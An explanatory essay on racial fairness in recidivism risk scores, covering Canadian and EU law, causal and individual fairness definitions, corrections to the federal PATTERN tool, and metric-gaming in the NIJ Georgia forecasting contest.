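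Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about a prisoner is accurate. The court held that this duty applies to risk scores, which the service had disputed. It found that the service had breached the duty because it had known of the concern about the tools for years and had not checked them. According to Law Times, the court also relied on a section of the same law that recognises systemic discrimination against Indigenous prisoners.

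Ewert won a declaration but lost his constitutional claims, including one about equality. The trial judge had found the facts too undeveloped to decide the equality claim, according to vLex's *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015). The court found that the service had not done enough to check whether the tools were biased, but it did not find that they were.

The ruling therefore doesn't determine which facts may count. A tool could keep an employment item, however strongly it reflected disadvantage, if research showed that the tool predicted as well for Indigenous prisoners as for others. A similar duty in the United States would be a greater threat to PATTERN's general scale, which underpredicts reoffending by Native American men and overpredicts it for Black men.

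Progress since the ruling has been slow. The Government of Canada's *Summary of CSC advancement* reports that the prison service and the University of Regina finished a four-year project on a culturally informed risk tool for Indigenous prisoners in 2023–24. In 2024–25, six years after the ruling, the service began examining how to apply the findings.

The European Union's AI Act bans the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence and level of debt among its examples of such characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime on the basis of objective, verifiable facts.

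Because of the word "solely", a score that used only a man's age, address and work history would probably be illegal, but adding his convictions would probably make it legal, even if work history kept the same weight. The Act classes tools of the second kind as high-risk when the police or prison authorities use them to assess reoffending. Their makers must examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. The Act may not cover a simple points scale at all, because its definition of an AI system leaves out software that only follows rules written by people.

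The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The rules for high-risk tools were due to follow in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards that would show developers how to comply. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

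### Counterfactual fairness

None of these legal rules asks directly whether injustice produced a fact. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, comes closer. It requires that a person's score would have been the same had their race been different:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a), for every score y and every other group a′

Here A is the person's race and X stands for the other recorded facts about them. Ŷ(a) is the score they get with their actual race, and Ŷ(a′) is the score they would have got with race a′. Both scores are for the same person, so both depend on that person's actual facts. Only the facts that race affects may change in the imagined case where the person's race is a′.

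Applying the condition requires a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A simple graph for a parole score might look like this:

```
race → schooling ────────────→ employment history ──→ score
race → employers' decisions ─→ employment history ──→ score
race → policing ─────────────→ age at first arrest ─→ score
date of birth ───────────────→ current age ─────────→ score
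```

A fact lies downstream of race if the arrows lead from race to it. Kusner and colleagues showed that a score is counterfactually fair if it uses only facts that are not downstream of race. Current age passes, while employment history and age at first arrest do not. (Race could affect a man's age at his parole hearing if courts gave his group longer sentences, but it could not affect his age on a given day.)

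In the invented employment example, the condition fails if race causes the whole difference in unemployment and belonging to group B never helps anyone find a job. If the 1,000 people in group B had belonged to the other group, 300 of them would have been unemployed instead of 600. Nobody can tell which 300 of the unemployed would have had work, so each of the 600 has a score of 0.467 in the real world and an even chance of 0.467 or 0.336 in the imagined one. The two sides of the formula differ, so the score is unfair to all 600.

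Besides employment, the condition excludes criminal history wherever race affects it through uneven policing or prosecution. Criminal history is the largest item on PATTERN's general scale for men, and without it, current age would be the only large item left. A man's score would then depend mainly on his age and hardly at all on his crimes, which is the reverse of Monahan's rule. The racial gap would not disappear either, because the racial groups in prison differ in age.

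#### Allowing some paths and not others

A designer who finds this too strict can instead block only some of the paths by which race affects the score. In path-specific fairness, developed by Silvia Chiappa and others, the designer marks each path in the graph as fair or unfair. A person's score must then stay the same if their race is changed along the unfair paths only.

Suppose that a designer objects to discrimination by employers but accepts differences that come from schooling. Let S(a) be the schooling a person would have with race a. The score must then satisfy:

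P(Ŷ(a, S(a)) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, S(a)) = y | X = x, A = a)

The first term in the brackets after Ŷ, the race that employers respond to, differs between the two sides of the condition, while schooling stays the same. Devah Pager's hiring experiment in Milwaukee measured something close to this path, because the Black and white applicants reported equal schooling. However, a gap in callbacks does not show how many months of work a particular prisoner lost to discrimination, which the condition requires us to estimate.

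The designer also has to decide which paths to mark as unfair, since the graph doesn't show this. A designer who thinks a segregated school is as unjust as a prejudiced employer will block both paths into employment history and have to drop the item. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues let a designer declare a fact to be "resolving", meaning that race may legitimately affect the score through it. A designer who declares employment resolving can keep the whole item. The two designers may agree on every arrow in the graph and still disagree about employment, for the same moral reasons as before.

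#### Whether race can be changed on its own

Some philosophers and legal scholars object that the world imagined in counterfactual fairness makes no sense, because it changes a person's race while leaving the rest of him the same. A parole score depends on decades of a person's life, and if his race had been different from birth, it is hard to say which facts about him should stay fixed.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that attempts to isolate the effect of race suffer from a flawed idea of race as well as a shortage of data. She and Lily Hu both argue that being Black in the United States is partly a matter of how institutions treat a person. Removing segregated schools and heavier policing to isolate the effect of race therefore removes part of what race is.

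The formula is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on how a person's life would have gone under different circumstances, which nobody can observe. The records of released prisoners may fit several causal graphs equally well, so two auditors could use the same data, draw different arrows and reach opposite conclusions, with no experiment to decide between them.

A defender can keep most of the idea by asking a narrower question. An auditor could ask what a man's age at first arrest would have been if police had caught offenders in his neighbourhood as often as they did elsewhere, rather than if his race had been different. A city could make that change in policing. The answer would still count against using age at first arrest but not against using current age. But the auditor would need to know how often people in each neighbourhood offended without being caught, and arrest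 records do not contain that.

### Individual fairness

Individual fairness avoids imaginary lives by comparing real people. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that similar people should get similar results:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Individual fairness requires that a model's results for two people differ by no more than the people themselves do. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, connect this rule to a 1920 decision in which the Supreme Court said that equal protection means treating alike "all persons similarly situated". They found that laws and regulations on risk tools address permitted inputs and differences between groups, but mostly do not address individual fairness.

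Whether a difference in scores is unfair depends on how d measures similarity. The two invented men with the same record, aged 24 and 45, score 43 and 22 on PATTERN's general scale. If d ignores age, the distance between them is zero and the 21-point difference is unfair. If d includes age, the difference may be acceptable. The same is true of two men who differ only in their work history. Someone has to decide which facts may count before using the formula.

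#### What people think is fair

In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) surveyed the public to study whether race, sex and age are relevant to judging fairness. They showed 234 American graduates 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two people in each pair had similar criminal records, but a model had rated one low risk and the other high risk. Participants said whether the different ratings were fair. One group saw only the criminal records, and each of the other groups also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

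The researchers reasoned that if showing a fact made people more willing to accept different ratings for similar defendants, a measure of similarity should leave that fact out. At the end, they also asked all participants which facts a model should use as inputs.

| Fact shown | Different ratings judged fair | Participants who would use the fact as an input |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record only | 54.0% | 91.5% |
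| Record and race | 55.9% | 6.0% |
| Record and sex | 54.2% | 17.5% |
| Record and age | 58.5% | 35.5% |

None of the differences in the middle column was statistically significant. Some participants also gave written reasons. In 11 of the 13 that mentioned race, the participant called the ratings unfair and said or implied that race should make no difference. Age came up in 66, and in 62 per cent of those the participant used it to justify the different ratings, often by saying that a younger person has more time left to commit crimes.

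The paper concludes that a measure of similarity should include age and sex but ignore race. The ratings do not support that distinction, since they hardly changed whichever fact participants saw. If anything, age had the largest effect, which by the researchers' reasoning would count against including it. They base their conclusion instead on the arguments that courts scrutinise age and sex less strictly than race, and that rates of violence differ by age and sex. For race, they imagine two otherwise identical defendants, a Black defendant rated high risk and a white defendant rated low risk. Almost everyone would call that unfair, and a measure that included race might fail to flag it.

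The answers about inputs are clearer evidence of what these participants thought. They accepted age more readily than sex, and sex more readily than race, which is the same order as the levels of scrutiny. But nearly two-thirds did not want a model to use age. The researchers had offered bonuses for judgements that matched common sense, which may have encouraged people to give the answers they expected others to give.

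Opinions of this kind can be used to test whether a model is fair. After an early survey of 100 online workers about the inputs to a risk tool, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defined a model's "process fairness" as the share of people who consider all its inputs fair. They measure it in three ways: before people know what an input does, after they learn that it makes the model more accurate, and after they learn that it widens the gap between groups. If the Maryland participants' answers about inputs count as judgements of fairness, a model that used current age could score no higher than 35.5 per cent on the first measure. Nguyen and colleagues did not ask about employment.

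## What happens when a proxy is removed or corrected

Designers who want to reduce a risk score's dependence on a proxy feature can drop the feature or correct its weight. They can also keep the same inputs and change the cut-offs or the outcome that the score predicts.

### Dropping the feature

Dropping the feature is the most common remedy. Virginia's sentencing tool for nonviolent offenders counted employment and marital status until a 2012 revision removed both, according to Yang and Dobbie. They also say that the federal Salient Factor Score leaves out employment because its designers thought it "heavily correlated with race", but that reason does not appear in the Parole Commission's own history of the score. Yang and Dobbie also wrongly list age among the facts the score excludes.

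In the invented example of 2,000 people leaving prison, unemployment is the only input, so a score without it cannot rank anyone. Real scores have other inputs, and some of them will substitute for unemployment if it is removed.

Suppose unemployment adds 0.10 to a person's risk, and neighbourhood adds nothing once employment is known. In one neighbourhood, 60 per cent of people were unemployed before prison, compared with 30 per cent elsewhere. A model with both inputs gives neighbourhood a weight of zero. If the designers drop employment and refit the model, neighbourhood gets a weight of 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.30), or 0.03.

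The average score in that neighbourhood is 0.03 higher than elsewhere both before and after the change. If the city is segregated, the racial gap remains too. But the 40 per cent of residents who had jobs now get the same extra points as their unemployed neighbours, so the change hurts the people in the disadvantaged group who had the best records.

A designer could drop every input correlated with race. In the 1980s, Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner of the RAND Corporation examined that option for sentencing and parole guidelines in *Guideline-Based Justice*. They found that many predictors of reoffending were also correlated with race, and that leaving them out made the predictions less accurate.

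A rule that excludes every input correlated with race may leave nothing to build a score from. Yang and Dobbie tested the inputs of a typical pretrial tool on court records from New York City, including age, current charge, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates, and found that every one was correlated with race. They conclude that excluding only some inputs, as most designers do, satisfies nobody. Excluding employment discards information about risk within each racial group, while criminal history stays in the score and still acts as a proxy for race.

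### PATTERN without two of its items

In 2020, the Department of Justice removed age at first arrest and voluntary surrender from the federal PATTERN tool. Its January update, *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), put the loss of accuracy at about one per cent and called it acceptable "if it prevents the actual or perceived perpetuation of any bias". The AUC of the men's general scale fell from 0.80 to 0.79, and for Black men it stayed at 0.78. The department added items on recent good conduct and counted more programmes at the same time, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the two removals.

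When consultants to the National Institute of Justice tested the revised scale on people released in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, it still overpredicted general recidivism for Black men by about one percentage point relative to white men with the same score. Removing the two items may have reduced the error, but the scale kept current age and criminal history, which carry much of the same information.

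The current version's overprediction for Black men has also grown. It was too small to be statistically significant among the 2014–15 releases, but it was 2 points for 2016, 3 points for 2017 and 6.6 points for 2019. The consultants applied the same items and weights to every year's releases. The growth must therefore come from changes in the people leaving prison or in how police arrest them, and choosing better items in 2020 might not have prevented it.

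The consultants also tried to fix the scale one item at a time. They looked for the item whose link with reoffending differed most between racial groups, adjusted its points, refitted the model and repeated the process. This reduced the error for some groups, but they decided it was unworkable for five groups at once. Because PATTERN overpredicts for some groups and underpredicts for others, changing an item to bring one group closer to white men can move another further away.

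### When leaving out a characteristic harms the group

Some critics of PATTERN argued that its separate scales for men and women raised constitutional problems. The Department of Justice considered merging the scales but kept them separate because men outnumbered women almost six to one in the data, so a single scale would mostly describe men. Other tools that scored women on a model built for men had tended to overestimate women's risk of reoffending, and prisons and supervising officers had treated them more strictly as a result.

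Among people released in fiscal year 2019, the overall three-year rate was 44.8 per cent. A score that used no information about individuals would assign everyone that rate, which is 2 points too low for men and 13 points too high for women. In a real score, women's shorter criminal records would reduce the overestimate for women, but experience with other tools suggests that some of it would remain.

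Leaving out race can likewise hurt or help a group. It helps group B in the invented example, because the race-blind score understates the group's risk. On PATTERN's general scale, it hurts Black, Hispanic and Asian men, who reoffend less often than white men with the same score.

The National Institute of Justice calculated the point adjustments needed to equalise predictions across racial groups for men released in 2014 and 2015. Officials would need to subtract 1.4 points from every Black man's total, 3.4 from every Hispanic man's and 13.5 from every Asian man's, and add 15.2 to every Native American man's. The adjustment for Black men would need to be larger now. These adjustments would give men with identical records different scores because of their race, and courts would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny to them. Native American men would also be rated a much higher risk.

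### Correcting the weight

Yang and Dobbie propose a way to use race in building a score without using it to score anyone. They adapt a method from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, which has two steps:

1. Fit the model to past cases with race included, so that the other inputs do not absorb its effect.
2. When scoring a person, replace their race with the average value of race in the whole population.

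In the invented employment example, the first step gives unemployment its weight of 0.10 and membership of group B a weight of 0.10. Half of the 2,000 people belong to group B, so the second step adds 0.10 × 0.5 to everyone's score:

corrected score = 0.30 + 0.10 × U + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.35 + 0.10 × U

U is again 1 for an unemployed person and 0 for anyone else. The table compares this score with the alternatives.

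| Score | Unemployed | Employed | Gap between the groups' averages | Average understatement of group B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race left out | 0.467 | 0.336 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Weight corrected | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Unemployment dropped | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0 | 0.065 |

The correction removes the proxy effect and narrows the gap between the groups' average scores, but the scores are still miscalibrated. People in group B are rearrested 5 percentage points more often than their corrected scores predict, whether or not they had a job, and people in the other group 5 points less often. The average error is slightly larger than before because the proxy effect had supplied some of the missing information about race. A board that wants a score to mean the same thing for both groups would have to use race directly, which would make the gap in average scores 0.130.

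The correction doesn't change anyone's place in the ranking either. Unemployed people still score higher than employed people, so a board that released the half with the lowest scores would make the same decisions as before. In a score with many inputs, the correction can change the ranking by shrinking some weights more than others.

The size of the change depends on how strongly the inputs correlate with race. In Yang and Dobbie's invented example, a criminal record is far more common among Black defendants, and race adds a great deal to the predicted chance of missing a court date. A model that leaves out race gives a criminal record a weight of 70.7 percentage points, and the correction reduces it to 54.1. The gap between the average Black and white scores falls from 35 points to 27.

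Yang and Dobbie say the remaining gap is not "unwarranted", because they define an unwarranted gap as one that comes from race directly or through proxy effects. Someone who objects to the employment item because discrimination put people out of work will not accept that, since the corrected score still adds 0.10 for unemployment, whatever caused it. The method also doesn't distinguish employment from age. It would remove the proxy effect of being under 30 in the same way, although race does not affect anyone's age.

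The method also treats the records as accurate, so it does not correct distortions from uneven policing. To reduce these, Yang and Dobbie suggest a second method, which fits the model to white people only and applies its weights to everyone. They reason that biased policing is less likely to distort white people's records. In the employment example, this would score unemployed people at 0.40 and employed people at 0.30, understating group B's recorded risk by 0.10. That would be an improvement only if the extra rearrests in group B resulted from uneven policing.

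#### The test in New York

Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on pretrial release in New York, where the law let judges consider only whether a defendant would return to court. They used 264,379 cases of Black and white men arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 and released before trial. Black men made up 76 per cent of the cases. About 16 per cent of the Black defendants and 10 per cent of the white defendants missed a court date.

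With the other inputs held fixed, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court. Leaving race out changed most of the other weights only slightly. Being ten years older lowered the predicted chance of missing court by 2.8 points in the model without race and by 2.6 points in the model with it, so about 7 per cent of the weight on age came from age acting as a proxy for race. The share was about 11 per cent for a drink-driving charge. The model had no employment item, so the test did not measure the proxy effect of work history.

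The researchers then simulated a rule that released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk:

| Model | Black share of those released | Missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Weights corrected | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted to white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Leaving out race raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 percentage points, and correcting the weights raised it by another 0.9. In this model, proxies therefore offset only a small part of the effect of leaving out race.

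Yang and Dobbie estimate that the correction would have released 3,500 more Black defendants across the city over the five years and led to 76 more missed appearances. The 3,500 is scaled up to a larger number of cases than the sample, where 0.9 points comes to about 1,200 cases. Because the rule releases a fixed number of people, each additional Black defendant released means one more white defendant detained.

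The benefit shrinks as a city releases more people. The correction raised the Black share by 0.4 points at a 70 per cent release rate and by 0.05 points at 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, the white-only model did slightly worse than the race-blind one: it released a smaller share of Black defendants and led to more missed appearances. It also gave older defendants less than half as much credit for their age as the other models did, at 1.2 points per ten years.

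The results were similar when the researchers predicted rearrest instead of missed appearances, which makes them more relevant to parole. But the data cover only people whom judges released, and those people may differ from the defendants who stayed in jail. Parole data have the same weakness, since nobody knows how prisoners who were denied parole would have behaved.

#### Using race to remove its influence

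Correcting a proxy is legally difficult because a government must collect data on race and put it into the model to stop race from affecting the scores. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz say that such a process "explicitly discriminates" to prevent the effects of discrimination. In 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of no agency that used either of their methods, and thought the likely reason was fear of a constitutional challenge.

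They argue that the correction satisfies the anti-classification rule, because two people who differ only in race always get the same score. They add that courts do not apply strict scrutiny every time officials consider race. Courts have allowed police to include race in suspect descriptions and the government to ask about it in the census. In cases about electoral districts, the Supreme Court has said that awareness of race does not trigger strict scrutiny unless race overrides the other criteria.

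A challenger could answer that the corrected weights would affect how long people stay in prison, while a census form does not. Officials would also be choosing those weights because of their racial effects, and under *Washington v. Davis* a rule that looks neutral can be challenged for having a racial purpose. A white prisoner whose risk rating rose after the correction might sue on that basis. Officials could reply that the correction is meant to remove an advantage or penalty that race created, not to give one. The outcome may depend on whether judges read anti-classification as a ban on treating people differently by race or as a ban on using race at all.

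### Moving the cut-offs

The Department of Justice took a legally safer course with PATTERN by setting new risk boundaries that are the same for every race. In April 2022 the attorney general raised the boundary between low and medium risk on both general scales. For women, medium risk now begins at 39 points, up from 35 in the version tested in December 2021. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) lists three aims for the change: making more people eligible for extra time credits, reducing racial disparities and continuing to protect the public.

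The change narrowed the disparities between white prisoners and every other group on both scales, except that the ratio between white and Hispanic women stayed the same. The department acknowledged that the change would not correct the overprediction itself.

The location of a boundary between risk ratings matters because the size of the prediction error varies along the scale. In the National Institute of Justice's 2021 review, the women's general scale overpredicted risk for Black women by about 6 percentage points on average. At a score of 35, the old boundary, the error was about 10 percentage points. White women with that score had a 54 per cent chance of reoffending, compared with about 44 per cent for Black and Hispanic women.

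A rough before-and-after comparison is possible for men. The first two columns show men released in 2017, rated using the December 2021 boundaries, and the last two show men released in 2019, rated using the current ones. Medium and high ratings count as higher risk.

| General scale, three years | White, old cut-offs | Black, old cut-offs | White, new cut-offs | Black, new cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
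| Predictive value | 69% | 67% | 71.6% | 65.6% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 50% | 19.0% | 40.6% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 14% | 37.0% | 22.5% |

The false positive rate is lower for both groups under the new boundaries, and the gap between them is about four points narrower. But the scale also gives a low rating to more of the men who go on to reoffend. The gap in predictive value has widened, probably because the overprediction grew between the two years and not because of the boundaries. The columns describe different men, so comparing them cannot show the exact effect of the change.

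### Predicting a different outcome

If arrests are a biased measure of reoffending, the designers could train the score to predict an outcome other than arrest. Critics of PATTERN suggested two alternatives.

One proposed correction was to stop counting people as reoffenders if they returned to prison only for violating the terms of their supervised release. Critics believed that officials revoked release more readily for Black and Hispanic people. The Department of Justice checked the records of 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015 and found that such violations were the only form of reoffending for 7.9 per cent of white people, 7.5 per cent of Hispanic people and 7.3 per cent of Black people. Removing them would therefore have lowered the white rate most and slightly widened the gap between Black and white people, although the change was meant to help Black people. The figures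 do not show whether officials treated similar conduct alike.

The second suggestion was to predict new convictions instead of arrests. In 2020 the department rejected this because it estimated that half the reconviction data was missing. Some states report only arrests, and the prison system cannot make them report more. Convictions also come later than arrests. A man arrested for murder two and a half years after release and convicted eight months later would count as a success in a three-year study, so researchers would need to follow people for about five years.

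The prison system's project with the University of California, Berkeley, is meant to fill these gaps, but the National Institute of Justice says only that a successful measure of reconviction could inform PATTERN.

Better outcome data, such as reconvictions instead of rearrests, might at first make PATTERN's overprediction for Black men look larger. Suppose that 60 per cent of white men and 54 per cent of Black men with the same score are rearrested. Suppose also that police arrest Black men on weaker evidence, so that 70 per cent of the white men's arrests lead to a conviction but only 60 per cent of the Black men's do. The reconviction rates would then be 42 and 32 per cent, and the overprediction would grow from 6 points to almost 10. Designers would have to refit the model to reconvictions, and the gap would narrow only if the new weights relied less on features that predict arrests on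 weak evidence.

### Paying for fairness in the Georgia contest

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice offered prizes to encourage fairness in the design of risk scores. It published the records of about 26,000 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015 and invited teams to predict who would be arrested in each of the three years after release. For the second and third years, the teams also received supervision data, including the share of days each person had been employed.

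The institute measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting an arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0. For the fairness prizes it combined this with a penalty:

fairness score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − difference between Black and white false positive rates)

A prediction counted as a false positive if it put the chance of arrest above 0.5 and the person was not arrested. George Mohler and Michael Porter (2021) showed the weakness of this rule in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*. Only about 30 per cent of people were arrested in the first year, so few predictions came near 0.5. A team could lower any that exceeded the cut-off to just under it, and the model would then predict no arrests. Both false positive rates would be zero, and the penalty would disappear.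 In their tests, this trick did as well as or better than much more sophisticated ways of making a model fair.

The employment example shows that the penalty has little to do with proxies. The race-blind scores of 0.467 and 0.336 are both below 0.5, so they incur no penalty despite the proxy effect, and their fairness score is 0.765. A team that used race openly but entered 0.49 instead of 0.50 for the 600 unemployed people in group B would also avoid the penalty. Its predictions would be slightly more accurate, so the rule would reward it for using race directly, with a fairness score of 0.767.

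Lowering the top predictions also gives the same score to everyone above the cut-off, and those are the people a parole board most needs to tell apart.

In the Georgia records, the more accurate of Joshi's two models also had the smaller racial gap in predicted success, which suggests that a designer may not have to give up accuracy to narrow the gap.
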